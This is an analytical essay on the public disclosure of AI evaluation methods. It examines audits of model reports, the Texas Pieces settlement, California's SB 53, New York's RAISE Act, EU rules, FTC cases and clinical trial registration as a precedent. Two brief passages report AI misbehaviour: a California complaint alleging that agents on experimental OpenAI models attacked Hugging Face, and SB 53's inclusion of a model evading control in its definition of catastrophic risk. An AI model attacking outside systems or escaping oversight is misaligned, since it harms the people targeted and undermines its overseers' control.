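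The entry on graders also lets readers estimate how many errors both doctors missed, which they could not do if it said only "expert review." Doctor A found 25 of the 35 errors that Doctor B found, or about 71%. If Doctor A found the same share of all the errors, the 40 on Doctor A's list imply a total of about 56 (40 × 35 / 25). The two doctors found 50 between them, so both missed about six. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the doctors worked independently and that all errors were equally easy to spot. Subtle errors are hard for everyone, so the doctors probably both missed more than six.

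The counts belong on the list, even though they are strictly results rather than method, because nobody can calculate a rate's uncertainty without them. A company that already publishes a rate also reveals little more by publishing the two numbers it divided.

Even a full statement may not let an outsider reproduce a score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen public tests and compared the answers with the official records. On one test, the official run and the rerun followed the same method but used different questions, because a change in data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, each scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. The researchers noticed the empty answers because they had the individual outputs, and a description of the method would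 not have exposed them. A good rule would therefore also require developers to publish individual outputs for public benchmarks, though a hospital supplier could not publish outputs based on patients' records.

### Three detailed model reports

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so their totals are out of 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met for at least one test. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusions.

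The figure of 16 combines the best entry for each criterion from any of the reports. Disclosure for individual tests was much less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Still, the combined figure is useful for judging what a law could reasonably demand. Google published confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores but no confidence intervals. A developer can hardly argue that either item is too costly or sensitive to publish when a direct competitor has published it. Reed and colleagues think developers could close some of the gaps by copying a few facts, such as the number of questions, from a benchmark's original paper.

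The study probably makes the industry look better than it was, because the reports selected were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little to assess. But the study was also harsh on developers, because it judged their reports against STREAM, which came out later, and counted only information in the model reports themselves. A human baseline given only in the benchmark's original paper therefore earned no credit, although a determined reader could have found it.

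The scoring also took some judgement. Two of the authors assessed most tests separately and settled disagreements with the third, though only one made the initial assessment of Google's report. All three had helped to write STREAM. They finalised their assessments after sending them to the companies and considering objections. The reports are more than eighteen months old, newer models have overtaken those they describe, and the authors thought reporting had been getting more detailed. The study is therefore better evidence of which items developers tend to leave out than of how much they leave out today.

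### The Evaluation Cards audit

The much larger audit by Reuel and colleagues, from June 2026, requires less information about each result. For an ordinary benchmark, it checks only for the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words) and the maximum output length. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 lacked at least one required setting, which is the 96.5% mentioned earlier. For tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, the audit also requires a record of the plan and the limits the agent worked under, and both were missing in every case.

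Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that developers disclose less about how they ran their tests than outsiders do.

The audit's results may partly reflect how its data were collected. They come from the database that Batzner and colleagues describe, where contributors and software collect scores from leaderboards, papers and test logs. About 71% of the evaluation runs came through alphaXiv, a site built around research papers. The database leaves unknown settings blank, so a blank can mean that the developer never published the setting, or that it was in an appendix and nobody copied it. Test logs usually record settings automatically, but copied tables of scores usually do not include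 them, so outsiders who contribute logs would look more open than developers whose scores came from a table.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits the limits of its sources, but they also describe the gaps as properties of the public record. That description seems too strong for the comparison of developers with outsiders. Some developers do publish both settings. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives a temperature of 0.6 and a maximum of 32,768 tokens. A rate of exactly zero across 180 records seems more likely to result from how the records were collected than from 180 separate decisions not to disclose the settings. Someone could check this in perhaps a few days by opening the original reports for those 180 scores.

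The two settings are also a rough measure of openness. Some reasoning models do not let users set a temperature, so a missing temperature may be harmless. A record with both settings could still omit the prompt and the scoring rule.

Dhar and colleagues filled in evaluation cards for individual models themselves, which provides a small check that does not depend on the database. Their card for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, names the metric for all nine capability benchmarks. Their card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base has no metric for six of eleven, and no safety results. So some of the gaps are real, and developers differ a lot. The audit's safest conclusion is that developers' settings rarely reach the databases where people compare models, which is still a problem for buyers who rely on them.

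### Wider surveys of disclosure

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that provides a template but does not require developers to use it. The section on training was filled in most often, and those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Many of these cards describe models uploaded by individuals and small teams, so the study is weak evidence about the largest companies.

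The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This overstates the decline in openness, because the 2025 edition rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Scores also fell for most companies included in both years, with drops of 29 points for Meta, 14 for OpenAI, 5 for Anthropic and 2 for Amazon, though the new indicators may explain some of that too.

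Only about ten of the indicators concern evaluations, and the rest cover topics such as training data, energy use and customers. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how well a company discloses its evaluation methods. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluation results but gave limited information about their methods and too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

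IBM scored 95, so at least one large company can disclose extensively. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. If so, companies will tend to report voluntarily only about as much as their competitors do, which is a fairly good argument for making some reporting compulsory.

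### Leaks, dangerous details and trade secrets

Developers have three serious reasons for keeping parts of a method private. Published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Details of a biological test could help someone make a weapon. And a company may have spent a lot of money working out how to get the best performance from its model.

Most of a method statement, including the definition of an error, the unit of count and the graders' qualifications, can be published without revealing any test questions. Reed and colleagues propose publishing a single sample question. A future model that memorised it would gain at most 3 percentage points on a 33-question test, like Anthropic's private one on bioweapons knowledge, and at most 0.2 points on a 500-question test. The developer could also drop the question from later scoring.

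This reply is weak because the developer chooses the sample. STREAM requires a statement on whether the sample is representative, and one model answer places its question at the 54th percentile of difficulty, but readers cannot confirm that. An outsider could draw the question at random instead. Patients' privacy would be the obstacle for the summarising tool, but an invented record could serve as the sample.

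For dangerous material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend redaction. Their example hides the pathogen, the genetic modification and roughly 1,000 words of the answer. The remaining text shows that the question requires a step-by-step laboratory protocol with a way of verifying success, so a reader can tell that the test covers planning as well as recall of facts. This is more informative than a one-line description, but readers cannot judge from the redacted text whether the answer deserved its high score.

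Security also does not fully explain current practice. OpenAI published redacted test material in a 2024 study of biological threats, yet none of the three reports from 2025 included even a redacted question. A disclosure law that allowed redactions should probably require developers to give a reason for each one. Otherwise, they could cite security to omit material that was merely embarrassing. Even with this requirement, developers will disclose the least to the public about the most dangerous capabilities, which people have the most reason to want to know about.

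The trade secrecy argument is most plausible for elicitation, since good prompts and tools can be worth money. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may hold back some of these details for commercial reasons, or because the details would help attackers. The argument is much weaker for the fields that most often make a marketing claim misleading. A competitor who learned that the summarising tool's error rate was measured per word and ignored omissions would learn nothing about how to build the tool. If a score depends on a secret setup that customers do not get, they at least need to know that.

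Where the details must stay private, the remaining option is attestation, a statement from an independent reviewer, which STREAM allows in place of publication. The reviewer might confirm only that it received the details, or might judge that the elicitation followed good practice. Reed and colleagues want the second, stronger kind. A useful rule would specify which kind it required and make the reviewer state what it had seen, how much time it had, and who paid it.

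Attestation also loses some of the benefit of publishing. Rivals, journalists and academics can read a public method statement, and any of them might notice a strange denominator. An attested statement depends on a single reviewer being competent and willing to object. That may be acceptable for tests related to bioweapons, because governments already have specialist staff for them. No comparable body reviews hospital summarising tools, and their makers have much less reason to keep the method from the public, since little in their method statements is dangerous.

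## What existing laws and settlements require

No law in the United States or the European Union requires every company that advertises an AI performance figure to publish a page like the one sketched for the summarising tool. The closest equivalent is a settlement that binds one company in Texas. Laws in California, New York and the EU cover far more of the industry, but they mostly require public summaries and reserve detailed methods for regulators. Two narrower American rules, on hospital software and on hiring tools in New York City, require more specific performance information. These rules differ in what triggers the duty, what the developer must state, who sees the statement, what the developer may withhold, and who enforces it.

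### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. By the time the company settled with the Texas attorney general, the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised low rates of hallucination, meaning false statements that the software presents as fact. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) lists "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates, each below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

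Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it had reported its rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention whether its products were safe. It also said that its rate relied on an independently developed system for classifying hallucinations by severity, and that the industry had no common system.

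Both sides could be partly right, since a company can count correctly under a definition that hospitals would find too narrow. The unit is also unclear, because *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) and The HIPAA Journal both repeat the figure of 1 in 100,000 without specifying it. A rate per summary would imply fewer than 54 severe hallucinations in 5.4 million summaries. A rate per word would imply fewer than 16,200 if summaries averaged 300 words, like those of the hypothetical tool.

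In late August 2024, the two sides asked a court to approve an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise that ends a consumer-protection investigation without an admission of guilt. When Pieces advertises a metric, benchmark or similar measurement, paragraph 17 requires the company either to disclose, clearly and conspicuously, what the measurement means and how it calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

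Requiring both the definition and the method closes a loophole, since a definition of "severe" would not show that the company divided by words, and a formula would not show which errors it had left out. In the assurance, Pieces also promised not to make unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy or its methods of measurement. It must give customers documents on the kinds of data and models behind its products, the products' intended uses, and their known limitations and risks.

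Paragraph 17 covers only the evaluation method, so it would not reveal milder errors or discarded versions of the software. Pieces could also avoid the duty by not advertising any figures, and hospitals might then have to choose between suppliers based on descriptions without numbers.

Pieces paid no fine, although Privacy World notes that Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The assurance runs for five years, until 2029, but the company can ask the attorney general to rescind it after one year. Under the Texas statute, breaking the assurance counts as initial evidence of a deceptive practice. The company would then have to rebut that evidence, which makes a second case easier for the state than the first.

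The Pieces settlement shows that a state can use an ordinary consumer-protection law to obtain a promise to disclose methods, but it is not yet evidence that the promise makes claims more accurate. Since the settlement, Pieces does not appear to have fully published how it defines and calculates its hallucination rate, and nobody seems to have compared its advertising from before and after.

### California's SB 53

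California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that makes a summarising tool for hospitals would normally be exempt, even if it built the tool on another company's covered model.

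California's SB 53 requires a covered developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The only content required in every report is basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses (AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must add "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

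The list does not include metrics, units counted, test setups or numbers of attempts. A developer could arguably comply by writing that it had tested whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, that the results stayed below its threshold, and that an outside laboratory had run some of the tests. Such a report would earn very few points under STREAM, the 28-criterion reporting standard. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their reports but expressly does not require it.

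Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This form of method disclosure has some value because the developer writes the framework before testing a particular model and must follow it. But a framework describes a general approach. A company could use it to explain why it tests knowledge of virology without mentioning that it would use the easier, single-answer version of the test.

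SB 53's ban on false statements may matter more than its reporting duty. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban can apply to a launch page or an interview as well as the official report, but not to marketing claims about other subjects. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases might count as a statement about catastrophic risk, but the model's score on puzzle games clearly would not.

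The law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final limit is $1 million per violation. The exception is sensible for honest mistakes, but it could also protect a developer that sincerely relied on a poor test. A court would have to decide whether that reliance was reasonable, and published standards such as STREAM could help.

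A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong forum post, worries that if misleading statements about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty, a company's safest course is to avoid the subject. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish summaries, but they can still keep those summaries short. A law that punishes misleading details more readily than missing ones will tend to produce fewer details, unless it also specifies which ones developers must include.

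SB 53 lets a developer redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are close to the safeguard that dangerous-capability tests need. However, the required document is only a summary, so a developer that would have to justify redacting the number of attempts it gave a model can omit that number without giving a reason.

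Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. By default, the office does not receive the test records.

The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers all frontier developers, but its penalties apply only to large ones. Only California's attorney general can sue for those penalties.

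The computing threshold is another weakness. A company that trains a model with less than 10^26 operations has no duties under the Act for that model, however capable or dangerous it is. The legislature anticipated this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and its replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

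The original version of New York's law came closer to mandating disclosure of evaluation methods. It required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The public would not necessarily have seen these records, but an investigator could have used them to check a published claim. The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no equivalent requirement. It requires the same public summaries as California's law, with the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and the same rules on redaction.

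Hochul's stated objection to the original bill was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair complaint about many of the bill's duties, but a strange reason for dropping the record-keeping duty, because whether someone else could repeat the experiment was a fairly clear test of compliance.

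The remaining differences from California are mostly small, but they favour the regulator. New York requires a developer's framework to describe its approach "in detail", a phrase missing from SB 53. Developers file summaries of internal risks quarterly with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and that office must agree to any other schedule. In California, developers can set another reasonable schedule themselves. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

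The new office may also consider additional publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. This power could affect evaluation claims more than the rest of the Act does. For example, the office might require the summaries to state the number of test items, the number of attempts and the comparison scores, without a new statute. It doesn't have to do this, and developers would probably challenge an ambitious rule in court.

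Neither state's law seems likely to change much at companies that already publish long model reports. Both let a developer meet the duty in an existing model card, and both legislatures acknowledged in their findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The laws should have more effect on a large company that publishes nothing, and they make it harder for the others to stop publishing.

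### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires much more detail about evaluation methods, but mostly in documents that are not made public. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation. Section 2 of Annex XI adds requirements for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers of these models must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and method of identifying limitations. They must also describe any adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers give the documentation on request to the European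 Commission's AI Office or to national authorities, which must protect any trade secrets in it.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report covers how the developer ran and scored its evaluations, which tasks they contained, and how it drew out the model's abilities. It also compares scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where these exist.

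Many of these items match gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the public reports of 2025. For instance, human baselines would have been useful in Google's virology results, and a comparison of test settings might have exposed the problem with OpenAI's single-answer version. The chapter also requires at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that the developer can't pick flattering examples. The AI Office can ask for more if the first five look odd.

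The public gets far less information than European officials do. The chapter requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A hospital or journalist might therefore see only a paragraph about an evaluation whose scoring rules are available to a European official. Withholding such details is harder to justify for a test of whether a model follows instructions than for one on biological weapons.

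The rules for high-risk systems require developers to inform the organisations that buy and use them. Article 15 requires the developer to declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. Buyers can often make better use of this information than the public can, since they can ask questions before signing a contract.

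The requirement to declare "accuracy metrics" could still prove weak. A developer might declare 98% accuracy without giving the confidence threshold or the version of the answer key, although details like these reversed rankings in experiments by Lu and colleagues. A separate technical file must explain why the metrics suit the system and include dated, signed test reports, but that file is for the authorities. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make the declared figures easier to compare.

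The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including accuracy declarations. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is therefore no European evidence yet on whether compulsory accuracy declarations improve claims.

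### Deception law without a disclosure rule

A government can act against a misleading figure without an AI disclosure law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. Under its version of the substantiation duty, a company must have a reasonable basis for its factual claims. If an advertisement refers to test results, the company must have the evidence it says it has.

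The FTC has applied these principles to several AI products:

- **Workado** advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the company had trained the detector to work on academic writing.
- **IntelliVision** claimed that its facial-recognition software had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged in 2024 that it lacked adequate evidence, and obtained an order requiring competent testing before any similar claim.
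- **DoNotPay** sold what it called a robot lawyer. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human one.

Workado's claim comes closest to a problem that method disclosure could solve. A buyer who knew that the detector was trained on academic writing would have had good reason to doubt that it was 98% accurate on marketing copy. DoNotPay had no relevant test to describe, so requiring it to publish its method would have helped only by making that harder to hide.

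Deception law can also apply to a figure that is literally true. Suppose the hypothetical summarising company advertises "1 severe error per 100,000" in large type and says in a footnote that the rate is per 100,000 words. A regulator could argue that a reasonable hospital buyer would assume it meant summaries, and that the footnote does not correct the overall impression. Disclosure would not necessarily protect the company, which is a significant advantage over a rule that companies can satisfy by putting the right sentence anywhere on their website.

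State attorneys general have similar powers. In October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports allegations of misleading statements about the product's safety. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. Florida had brought a similar case in June, from which EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, concludes that "No law has an AI exemption" (*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

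These suits are mainly about harm to users and broad assurances of safety, and the courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a disputed benchmark score. They do suggest that attorneys general will use old statutes against AI companies when the subject is alarming enough, though a misleading denominator in hospital software is less likely to prompt action by eight attorneys general.

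California's own case against OpenAI is closer to an evaluation claim. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how securely it tested experimental models. Agents running on those models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July. The complaint's title page cites the general unfair-competition law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair-competition law can also cover violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part.

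The complaint also illustrates the main weakness of relying on deception law. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If an attorney general with subpoena powers struggles to find out how a company ran its tests, ordinary customers have little chance of doing so. A disclosure duty would put at least the basic method on record before a dispute began and give prosecutors a specific statement to compare with the company's internal documents.

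### The free-speech objection

American companies can argue that a compulsory method statement violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. A court's ruling depends heavily on what kind of speech it thinks the law compels.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. The lawyer promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs, a distinction many readers would not have known. The Court held that a state could require the lawyer to explain it. A government may generally compel a seller to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

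The lawyer's advertisement was misleading in much the same way an AI error rate can be. It was true under a technical definition that customers did not know, so they were likely to misunderstand it. Requiring the summarising company to add "per word, counting severe errors only" looks like an easy case under *Zauderer*.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* is the most useful precedent for opponents of mandated disclosure. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated posts in those categories. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional. It said the reports went beyond ordinary commercial information and forced companies to express views on politically contested subjects. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show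 that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive that test, and California later agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

An AI developer could argue that the definitions of "bias", "harmful output" and "severe error" are also contested, and for some of these terms the argument would be reasonable. Asking a company what it considers political bias in a chatbot is uncomfortably similar to asking a social network what it considers extremism.

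The best reply is that the developer has already chosen a definition, calculated a number with it and used that number to sell a product. The state would be asking what the company did, and the company could add that it thinks other definitions are just as good. In *X Corp.*, by contrast, the duty to report did not depend on the company having advertised a hate-speech rate. This reply works best for rules like the Texas assurance, which apply only when a company chooses to publish a metric. (Pieces also agreed to its duty, so the settlement did not require a court to resolve the constitutional question.)

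SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more exposed to compelled-speech challenges than rules limited to advertising, because developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whether or not they advertise. A company might object that such an assessment is an opinion on a controversial subject. The states could answer that they require a summary of assessments the company conducts under its own framework and do not dictate its conclusions. Courts have also upheld some factual disclosures about health and safety even where nobody had made a deceptive claim. Whether they would do so for AI is not settled, and even a favourable ruling on one statute might depend on its exact wording.

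In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block another AI transparency law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, while a challenge by xAI, the developer of Grok, went ahead. The ruling is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, but it decided only a preliminary request, and facts about training data differ from judgements about risk. A rule on disclosing evaluation methods would probably be safest from legal challenge if it required only a short list of facts about a figure that the company has chosen to advertise. Requiring the company to explain why a metric is a fair measure of safety would be more informative but easier to challenge in court.

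### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC to issue a policy statement on how its deception law applies to them. That statement was supposed to address state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. A duty to explain an error rate does not require a model to alter its outputs, so it should be fairly safe from pre-emption on that ground.

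An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order and signed the amendments three months later. SB 53 expressly states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Both states let developers meet the duty to report safety incidents by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved, but neither allows this for the public summaries.

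A federal standard would give companies one set of rules to follow, and it could improve on the state laws if it required a few specific facts about each published figure. But it could also replace the states' modest duties with even weaker ones. General deception laws would be harder to override, because they apply to every industry and Congress would have to make an exception for AI.

### The rules compared

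| Rule | Trigger | What the company must state | Who sees it | What it may withhold | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas assurance (Pieces only) | Advertising a metric or benchmark | Its definition and method of calculation, unless the company uses the auditor option | Anyone who sees the advertising | Other results and the test data | Texas attorney general |
| SB 53 | Releasing or substantially modifying a frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | The public; a state office for internal use of models | Anything a summary can omit; redactions need a reason | California attorney general |
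| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with a more detailed framework | The public; a state office for internal use of models | As in SB 53 | New York attorney general; a state office can add rules |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Offering a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU | Evaluation criteria, metrics, methods and results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Everything, from the public | European Commission |
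| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signing the code and offering such a model | Scoring, elicitation, baselines and random samples | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Sensitive details, from the public | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Selling a high-risk system | Accuracy level, metrics and circumstances that affect them | Organisations that use the system | The full technical file, from buyers | Mainly national authorities |
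| US deception law | Making a misleading or unsupported claim | Nothing in advance, though omissions can be deceptive | Investigators and courts | Most evidence, until an investigation | FTC and state attorneys general |

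## Clinical trial registration: naming the main measure before the result

Neither the American AI laws nor the Texas settlement requires a company to name its main measure before it runs a test. Leading medical journals have required this of researchers since 2005, and outsiders have compared thousands of plans with the resulting articles. Their findings are probably the best evidence on whether people who publicly commit to a method keep to it.

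### Twenty measures of a useless drug

Suppose researchers test a heart drug that does nothing. They compare treated and untreated patients on 20 measures, such as blood pressure, weight and number of strokes. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the measures are independent, the researchers have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant difference.

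Half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one that makes it look good is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers had committed to a single measure, the chance would have been 2.5%. Real measures tend to move together (people with lower blood pressure also have fewer strokes, for example), and this usually reduces the chance of a fluke somewhat. But 20 is not a large number of results for a trial, since four measures taken on five dates would produce that many.

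As with the best of ten AI test runs, a full description of the lucky measure would not tell readers about the other 19.

### What a registry entry fixes

A trial registry is a public website where researchers file a dated plan. The World Health Organization's minimum entry covers the condition, the treatment, who may take part, the sample size, the main measures (primary outcomes, in medical terms) and key secondary measures, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review. NEJM Clinician also lists the timing of each assessment and the source of funding.

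The time of measurement needs to be set in advance because a treatment can look good at six months and useless at two years. The 2023 review cites a trial whose registered main measure was how well patients could see after six months, but whose published main measure was the rate of short-sightedness over three years.

The sample size matters for a similar reason. Researchers who check their data at five evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, have about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

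Many registry entries are too vague to commit researchers to one main measure. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (2023) checked whether main measures specified both how and when researchers would take them. Only 71 of 162 in registries did (44%), compared with 58 of 69 in journal articles (84%). A researcher who registers "lung function" can still choose the test and the date after seeing the data.

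### From a journal rule to a federal law

A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. At the time, many people suspected that researchers were switching measures, but *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004) noted that they had only case reports to go on. That study examined the practice systematically, using trial protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995.

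In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring that trials be registered before the first patient enrolled in order to be considered for publication. The policy gave researchers who wanted to publish in a leading journal a strong reason to register, although it was not a law. Thousands of journals now claim to follow it.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a federal requirement for many trials of drugs and medical devices. UW Clinical Trials' *FDA releases their first public Notice of Noncompliance to a Principal Investigator* explains that those in charge of a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and submit summary results within a year of finishing data collection for the main measure. The penalties include fines of up to $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation, and the loss of federal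 health funding. The registration deadline is slightly weaker than the journals' because it falls after the trial has begun, although results rarely emerge within three weeks.

For years, people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. Detailed regulations settled most of this when they took effect on 18 January 2017, almost a decade after Congress passed the Act. They exclude observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and the earliest drug trials, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. In February 2020, a federal court ruled that the duty to report results also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

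### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which studied 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Each tested a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

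Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), almost the same as the rate before 2000. The range depends on how many of the two trials that succeeded on their original main measure are also among the 12.

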